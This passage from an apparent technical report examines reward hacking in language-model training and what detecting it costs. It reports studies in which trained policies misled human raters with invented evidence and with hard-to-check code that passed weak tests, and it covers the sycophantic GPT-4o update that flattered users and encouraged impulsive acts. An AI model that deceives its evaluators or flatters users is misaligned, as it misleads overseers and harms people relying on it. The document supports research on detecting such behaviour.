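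The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, all paid more for correct verdicts. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. No evaluator knew whether an answer came from the policy before or after training. The false-positive rate here is the share of wrong answers that the evaluators accepted.

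| Task and reward | Raters' error rate, before and after training | False-positive rate, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised the human approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed how many answers were correct. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's code and wrote slightly more tests for it, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The trained policy wrote less readable programs, some of which were wrong but passed all of a rater's three to five tests. In the story task, it invented more convincing evidence and made self-contradictory arguments less often.

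The programming experiment also shows that a scorer can agree with people nearly as well as they agree with each other and still be exploitable. Wen and colleagues noticed that raters wrote roughly two simple tests per program, so they rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between raters. But both the reward and the raters missed errors that simple tests don't catch, and the policy learned to exploit this.

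### Flaws in the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models never saw the stories at all, so the policy could learn only to make its answers sound right. The original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, but their paper doesn't mention it. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to check.

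Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. They attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but their results don't support this. They had also switched to a newer policy model and had it reason before answering. When they cut the stories again and kept those changes, accuracy was near chance but the reward hacking didn't return. The effect seems to depend on several details of the set-up.

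They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming policy. Wen and colleagues' experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary training produces misleading answers. It is better evidence that experienced, well-motivated people can become worse at judging a policy's answers as the policy is trained, because the raters did make those mistakes. Such conditions could arise in practice whenever a scorer can't check the facts an answer relies on.

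High satisfaction doesn't rule out reward hacking either. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%. In a marketplace test, the training also made empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language more common.

### When users like the wrong thing

The sycophantic GPT-4o update shows a different weakness in human judgement. The approval of users who liked it in the A/B test was a poor measure of whether it was good for them, even if they weren't mistaken about any facts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

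Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its launch process. It gave more weight to favourable numbers than to a few people's vague doubts and launched the update. It finished the release on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing the update three days later.

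A bigger A/B test wouldn't have helped, because it would only have measured the same preference more precisely. Crowd votes such as Chatbot Arena's have the same limitation, since they are best at measuring what voters like. OpenAI now says it will block a launch over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good, and that it is adding sycophancy tests to its launch process.

This is a sensible change, but one case can't show how reliable expert doubts are. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. Developers could measure their reliability by having testers record concerns before seeing any scores, then checking later which ones proved justified. A recorded concern could also lead to a specific test. For example, if several testers think a model agrees too readily, developers can give it pairs of prompts in which users state opposite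 opinions and count how often it agrees with both.

### How a better policy can make a good scorer look bad

Even accurate human labels can lead developers to replace a scorer that works. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) consider a scorer that checks only one requirement of a good answer. In one of their examples, a maths answer must be correct and put the result in a box, but the scorer checks only for the box. The developers audit this scorer using labels for whether the whole answer succeeded.

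The audit uses a measure called AUC, the probability that the scorer gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Let q be the share of failures that have the correct format but the wrong result. Then

AUC = (1 − q) × A_own + q × A_cross

where A_own is the AUC when the failures have the wrong format, and A_cross is the AUC when they have the right format. A perfect format checker has an A_own of 1. Its A_cross is 0.5, because it gives the same score to every answer with the right format. Its overall AUC is therefore 1 − q/2, which falls as the policy learns the format.

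| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the right format | 42% | 98% |
| Fully successful answers | 30% | 65% |
| Failures with the right format (q) | 16% | 96% |
| AUC of the actual format checker | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| AUC of a perfect format checker | 0.92 | 0.52 |

The actual checker's A_own hardly changed (0.997 before training and 0.995 after), so it still worked very well. The audit made it look useless because the policy had almost stopped making the mistake the checker was meant to catch. Akter and colleagues' correlation tracking could raise a false alarm for a similar reason.

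The audit can even rank a worse checker above the perfect one. Suppose a rival checker has an A_own of 0.9 but is slightly able to recognise correct maths, which gives it an A_cross of 0.6. At q = 0.96, its AUC is 0.61 and the perfect checker's is 0.52. The rival has the higher AUC whenever q is above 0.5.

Cieślak and Łubiński then tested what happens when developers respond by retraining the scorer on the policy's latest outputs. The policy designed programs for processing heart signals, and the scorer checked whether each program would fit a device's time and memory limits. On the starting policy's outputs, the original scorer detected violations almost perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. After retraining on labels for overall success, its AUC on those outputs fell to between 0.52 and 0.91, depending on the policy and the type of scorer. When the researchers used the retrained scorer to help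 select the best of 16 programs, more of the selected programs broke the limits.

Even with correct labels for the limits themselves, the AUC fell to 0.77 in one of the four settings, because the trained policy produced too few violations for the scorer to learn from. Adding an equal number of the starting policy's outputs kept the AUC at 1.00 in all four.

The formula is exact, but the evidence about retraining comes from small scorers on one task with a fixed, checkable limit. The researchers didn't retrain a large language model judge or claim that any developer runs exactly this loop. But the problem could easily arise with rubrics if developers compare a judge's marks on one criterion with people's overall preferences.

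Developers should therefore have people label the individual criterion when they audit a judge's marks on it. They should also keep a collection of older failures, because the trained policy's answers show how good the policy is now but may contain too few examples of a mistake to test whether the judge can still catch it. If 96% of failed answers satisfy a criterion, developers would need to label about 1,250 of them to find 50 that violate it.

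### Making human judgement more reliable

Expertise probably helps raters most when they know what kind of flaw to look for. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something that ordinary users and automatic tests had missed, but the trained policies in Wen and colleagues' study misled raters who also had relevant experience.

More time should help with the story task. The stories average about 5,000 tokens and take roughly 15 minutes to read, but the raters had only three. The correct answers came from people without a time limit, so careful readers could find them. The programmers used over nine of their ten minutes on average, so they may have needed more time as well. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the limits, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Developers could measure it by giving some raters unlimited time on a random subset of items and comparing their verdicts with the other raters'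 verdicts.

Tools help only if they reveal errors that the policy hasn't learned to hide. Raters could run the programs, but their few simple tests gave them false confidence. The benchmark's tests, about 34 per problem, caught the errors. A language model could write more tests or point out weak arguments, though Wen and colleagues note that most research on such assistants hasn't tested them on subtly misleading errors. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activations. It had almost perfectly recognised flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on the policy that Wen and colleagues trained.

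Known answers offer the most direct protection. When Wen and colleagues trained policies on actual correctness, the policies improved at the task and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. Developers who can't verify most answers can still include unmarked questions with known answers in the raters' work, and measure the raters' false-positive rate separately for the starting and trained policies.

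Suppose a policy answers 60% of questions correctly both before and after training, and raters accept 90% of its correct answers each time. If they accept 30% of its wrong answers before training and 48% after, approval rises from 66% to 73% even though accuracy hasn't changed. A developer who saw only the approval rates would report progress. Testing the raters on questions with known answers would show that they accept more wrong answers, at least when the errors are factual. It wouldn't detect flattery, which has no answer key and needs separate tests.

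## What the protocols cost compared with standard evaluation

Standard evaluation takes little compute. Testing a reward model on RewardBench means scoring 5,970 answers. Measuring a win rate on 500 prompts takes 1,000 judge calls if each pair is judged in both orders. Neither requires new human labels.

The table compares this baseline with the procedures from earlier sections. Unmarked figures come from published experiments or follow from their designs. Those marked "est." are estimates that assume a person needs five minutes to judge an answer or a pair of answers, and one minute to mark each criterion. Calls in different rows can differ greatly in price because a reward model only reads an answer, while a judge also writes its verdicts.

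| Procedure | Model calls | Human time | Delay | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard evaluation | 5,970 scorings per reward model, 1,000 judge calls per policy | None | Under a day (est.) | Weak scorers, obvious failures |
| Pair test with six varied answers per problem | Up to 3,000 scorings per reward model | None for maths, 250 hours for open-ended answers (est.) | Under a day once built (est.) | Scorers likely to fail under optimisation |
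| γ | 512,000 scorings per reward model | None for maths | Up to days (est.) | Overoptimisation up to best-of-1,024 |
| Judge audit | 6,594 judge calls, 4,000 sampled answers | About a day to check the detectors (est.) | Hours | Known tricks that the policy already produces |
| k scorers during training | About k million | None | Small if they run in parallel (est.) | Exploits on which the scorers disagree |
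| Reference panel at 20 checkpoints | 18,000 | 53 expert hours per subject to validate (est.) | None if training continues | False credit from the training judge |
| Panel comparison without a rubric | 3,000 | None beyond validation | Hours (est.) | Flaws in the rubric |
| Stress test | About 10 altered versions per answer | 25 minutes per ten checkpoints, plus 300 hours for the original labels (est.) | 2.1% of training time | Formatting tricks |
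| Human labels for 300 pairs | None | 25 hours (est.) | Days (est.) | Mistakes that all the judges share |

### Tests before training

The policy generates one set of 512,000 answers for measuring overoptimisation (γ), and every reward model scores that same set. Kim and colleagues tested 14 reward models, which required about 7.2 million scores in total. Using 64 answers per problem instead of 1,024 would reduce the work to a sixteenth, but it would miss failures that appear only under harder optimisation.

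The test with three correct and three wrong answers per problem takes half as many scorings as RewardBench and predicts γ far better. The main expense is building it. In maths, a program can label the answers, but people would need about 250 hours to label 3,000 open-ended answers. At illustrative rates of $20 an hour for crowd workers and $100 for experts, that would cost $5,000 or $25,000.

The most direct test of a reward model is to train a policy with it, but Frick and colleagues consider this prohibitively expensive. In their experiment, each reward model had to score 128,000 answers before policy training could begin, and the human votes then took six days. Their benchmark requires scoring 113,836 answers, about 19 times as many as RewardBench, but it requires no training.

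The judge audit takes much less compute than a training run. Lyu and colleagues needed 6,594 calls per judge and 4,000 answers from the policy, about 5% of the number one training run produces. The audits together took about 12 hours on an L4, a small data-centre GPU, while an average training run took 4.8 hours on a much larger GPU.

The calls would still cost little with a paid judge. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol, so the audit would cost about $26 if each call used 500 input and 300 output tokens. Developers also have to check that their detectors recognise the tricks. In Lyu and colleagues' study, two people labelled 150 responses for this check.

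An audit can also show that a different judge would avoid the problem. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "{" on most problems, but Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the audit's 14 strings on at most 1.5% of problems.

### The price of a reference panel

Counting the starting policy, the panel in Mahmoud and colleagues' study graded 300 answers at each of 20 checkpoints. Their sample of 500 prompts had 12,956 criteria, or about 26 each, so three judges would give

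300 prompts × 26 criteria × 3 judges × 20 checkpoints = 468,000 verdicts

The paper's main text describes a separate call for each verdict, but the grading prompt in the appendix collects all the verdicts on an answer in one call, which reduces the number of calls to 18,000.

The number of verdicts depends on how many criteria the rubrics contain. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the source of these rubrics, reports an average of over 30 criteria per medical prompt. Rubrics written by people are often shorter. Those in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) average 10.4 criteria for general prompts and 18.0 for expert ones, and *Rubricon* (2026) gives averages of 7.4 to 30.5 for four sets of expert rubrics.

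Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. OpenAI charges $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. Both companies halve these prices for batch jobs, which don't need immediate results. The next table estimates the cost of a panel with these two judges and a third that is assumed to cost the same as Opus 5.5. Grading a whole rubric is assumed to take 3,500 input and 1,500 output tokens, and grading one criterion 2,700 and 60.

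| Method | Calls | Standard price | Batch price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric in one call | 18,000 | $1,190 | $590 |
| The same, with 3,000 tokens of reasoning per call | 18,000 | $2,810 | $1,400 |
| One call per criterion | 468,000 | $8,420 | $4,210 |

With 10.4 criteria per prompt instead of 26, the $590 would fall to about $330. Grading each criterion separately costs about seven times as much as grading them together, although reusing stored input, which Anthropic discounts heavily, would narrow the gap. Separate grading is probably not worth the money, because when Mahmoud and colleagues tried it on medical answers, the judges' agreement with experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

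The panel's cost hardly depends on the size of the policy, so it adds a smaller percentage to the cost of larger runs. Mahmoud and colleagues used about 576 H100 GPU hours to train the 7-billion-parameter policy, 960 for the 14-billion one and 3,072 for the 32-billion one. At an assumed $2.50 per GPU hour, a $590 panel would add 41%, 25% and 8% to the GPU costs, respectively.

Two related checks cost less. The self-internalization gap uses only the policy's own probabilities, so it requires no judge calls, but it does require 60,000 extra answers over 20 checkpoints, about 6% of the number the policy generates during training. Comparing the final and starting policies without a rubric takes 3,000 judge calls for 500 prompts, with three judges each seeing every pair of answers in both orders. This comparison, which exposed the flaw in the rubrics, costs roughly $60 at batch prices.

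### Adding scorers to training

A scorer used in training has to grade every answer the policy writes. In the medical runs, that was

12,519 prompts × 16 answers × 5 passes through the data ≈ 1 million calls

This is 56 times as many calls as the panel makes. With the same token counts as before, a scorer would cost about $1,100 at GPT-6 Luna's price ($0.10 and $0.50 per million tokens) and $22,000 at GPT-6 Sol's. Three scorers at Sol's price would cost about $66,000, far more than the GPUs. Batch discounts don't help, because the policy can't learn from an answer until that answer has been scored. Ordinary reward models cost much less to combine because they don't generate text, but each one takes up memory and has to process every answer.

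Developers should usually switch to a better judge before adding a second one. Li and colleagues trained the same 14-billion-parameter model with different judges. Its HealthBench score rose from 60.3 with a 7-billion-parameter judge to 66.2 with GPT-OSS-120B, but only to 66.4 with a judge about twice that size. HealthBench mostly rewards answers for what they include, so these gains may overstate the improvement in quality. Adding a second judge can also do harm, as plain averaging did in the RaRE experiments.

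Price and size don't reliably indicate which judge is better, so candidates are worth comparing with the panel first. Mahmoud and colleagues did this with 1,000 answers per subject, which would cost about $100 in panel calls at batch prices, plus the candidates' own calls. In medicine, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel's majority on 90.4% of criteria, close to the 120-billion-parameter version's 92.1%. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is similar in size to GPT-OSS-20B, agreed on only 61.9% and wrongly credited 37.1%.

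### The stress test and its human labels

Akter and colleagues report that the stress test adds 2.1% to training time and takes about 0.8 seconds per answer. In a 36-hour run like that of Mahmoud and colleagues, 2.1% is 45 minutes, enough to test about 3,400 answers one after another, or 340 at each of ten checkpoints, which is too few to measure a small amount of gaming precisely. Testing 2,000 answers at each checkpoint would add about 12% to training time.

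Checking doubtful rewrites takes people about 25 minutes per ten checkpoints. But collecting the study's original labels, from three raters for each of 1,200 pairs, would take 300 hours at five minutes per judgement. This would cost $6,000 at the assumed crowd rate or $30,000 at the expert rate.

Developers may be able to reuse existing thresholds, since those set on Llama-3-8B worked about as well on Mistral models (F1 score of 0.741) and Qwen models (0.727) as on Llama (0.732). The protocol still requires 100 labelled samples at the start and recalibration every 20 checkpoints. With three raters, each round would take about 25 hours.

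Akter and colleagues also tried a threshold that needs no labels, the 90th percentile of recent scores. It did nearly as well on their labelled data (F1 of 0.726). But in a steady run it would flag about a tenth of the answers even if none were gamed, and flagging a tenth triggers a response.

Human labels are also the main cost of validating a panel. Mahmoud and colleagues had about 3,200 expert labels per subject. At a minute each, these would take 53 hours and cost $5,300, about nine times the cost of running the panel. Labelling 300 pairs to correct a judge's win rate would take 25 hours per checkpoint and cost $500 with crowd workers or $2,500 with experts.

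This imbalance will probably grow as models become cheaper. If the cost of a given level of performance fell tenfold in a year, the $590 panel would cost about $60 next year. A developer who always wants the strongest judges will save less, because new flagship models are often expensive, though Anthropic's Opus 5.5 costs about a quarter as much per token as Opus 4. Expert time has no comparable reason to become cheaper, and better policies may take longer to judge.

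### False alarms, caution and missed exploits

False alarms also cost money. If an alarm has a 2.5% chance of going off at each checkpoint in a healthy run, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 checkpoints is 40%. Requiring two alarms in a row reduces this to about 1%, but delays the response to real hacking by one checkpoint.

Returning to a checkpoint 50 steps earlier would waste about four hours of Mahmoud and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter run, or $150 of GPU time. Abandoning a genuine improvement could cost much more. Penalising individual answers can also punish genuine improvements. Akter and colleagues' system wrongly flagged 3.2% of answers that had legitimately improved.

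Cautious scoring gives up some quality even when nothing goes wrong. Stopping reinforcement learning at half the ideal KL divergence loses about 5% of the possible gain, according to Gao, Schulman and Hilton's formula. The reward model trained to ignore paraphrasing was 1.7 to 5.7 percentage points less accurate on unaltered answers. These losses recur in every run that uses the method, though there is no standard way to convert them into money.

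Waiting for results can be expensive too. During a 12-hour batch job, the 7-billion-parameter policy would train for another 158 steps. If the results then showed that the run needed to stop, those steps would have wasted about $480 of GPU time. The batch discount saves $590 either way, so it is worth taking here. With 1,000 GPUs, the same delay could waste $30,000, and paying the standard price makes more sense.

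A check pays for itself if its cost is less than

chance of an exploit × chance that the check catches it × loss avoided

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious exploit and the panel would catch it 70% of the time. Using the panel at all 20 checkpoints is worth the cost if catching the exploit would save more than about $4,200. The 7-billion-parameter run costs about $2,500, including a judge at Luna's price, so avoiding one wasted run wouldn't justify using the panel at all 20. Using it at five checkpoints would cost about $150. If the panel still caught exploits just as often, the saving would need to be only about $1,100.

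For a model that people will use, the loss is much larger and harder to put a price on. The goblins and the sycophantic GPT-4o update both took up OpenAI staff time, and the GPT-4o update also exposed users to harmful answers.

### What to buy first

These budgets are for a run like the 7-billion-parameter medical one and exclude the cost of training. All prices are estimates.

**About $350** covers four evaluations. The judge audit ($26) and a comparison of candidate judges with the panel ($100) should come first, because replacing a bad judge before training is cheaper than repeating the run. The rest pays for using the panel at five checkpoints ($150) and comparing the final policy with the starting one without a rubric ($60). Someone on the team should also read about 50 of the final policy's answers, which takes about four hours and would expose a crude trick that fools every judge.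 Telling the training judge to resist manipulation costs almost nothing, as does stripping the formatting from 200 answers with a script and having the judge rescore them.

With a budget of **about $5,000**, most of the extra money should go to human labels, since adding judges can't reveal whether the panel itself is wrong. Three experts could label the same 100 pairs ($2,500), which is enough to test whether a judge can replace one of them. Labeling another 200 pairs once each ($1,670) would bring the total to 300, enough to correct the judge's win rate to within about five points. The remaining $440 or so would run the panel on 20 checkpoints instead of five, making it easier to find the best place to stop.

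With **about $50,000**, the first addition should be expert labels for 300 pairs at each of four more checkpoints ($10,000), because a correction measured at one checkpoint may not hold at the next. The second should be two repeat runs with different random seeds ($5,100). Mahmoud and colleagues lacked the compute for repeats, so they couldn't measure how much their results vary from run to run. The third should be expert labels for individual criteria ($5,300), to check whether the panel applies the rubric correctly to the trained policy's answers.

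A second training judge at GPT-6 Sol's price ($22,000) would make sense only after that, and only if the audit shows that it rejects tricks the first judge accepts. The full stress test can wait even at this budget, because expert labels for a study as large as Akter and colleagues' would cost $30,000 and would mainly detect formatting tricks that a script and a few hundred judge calls can often reveal.
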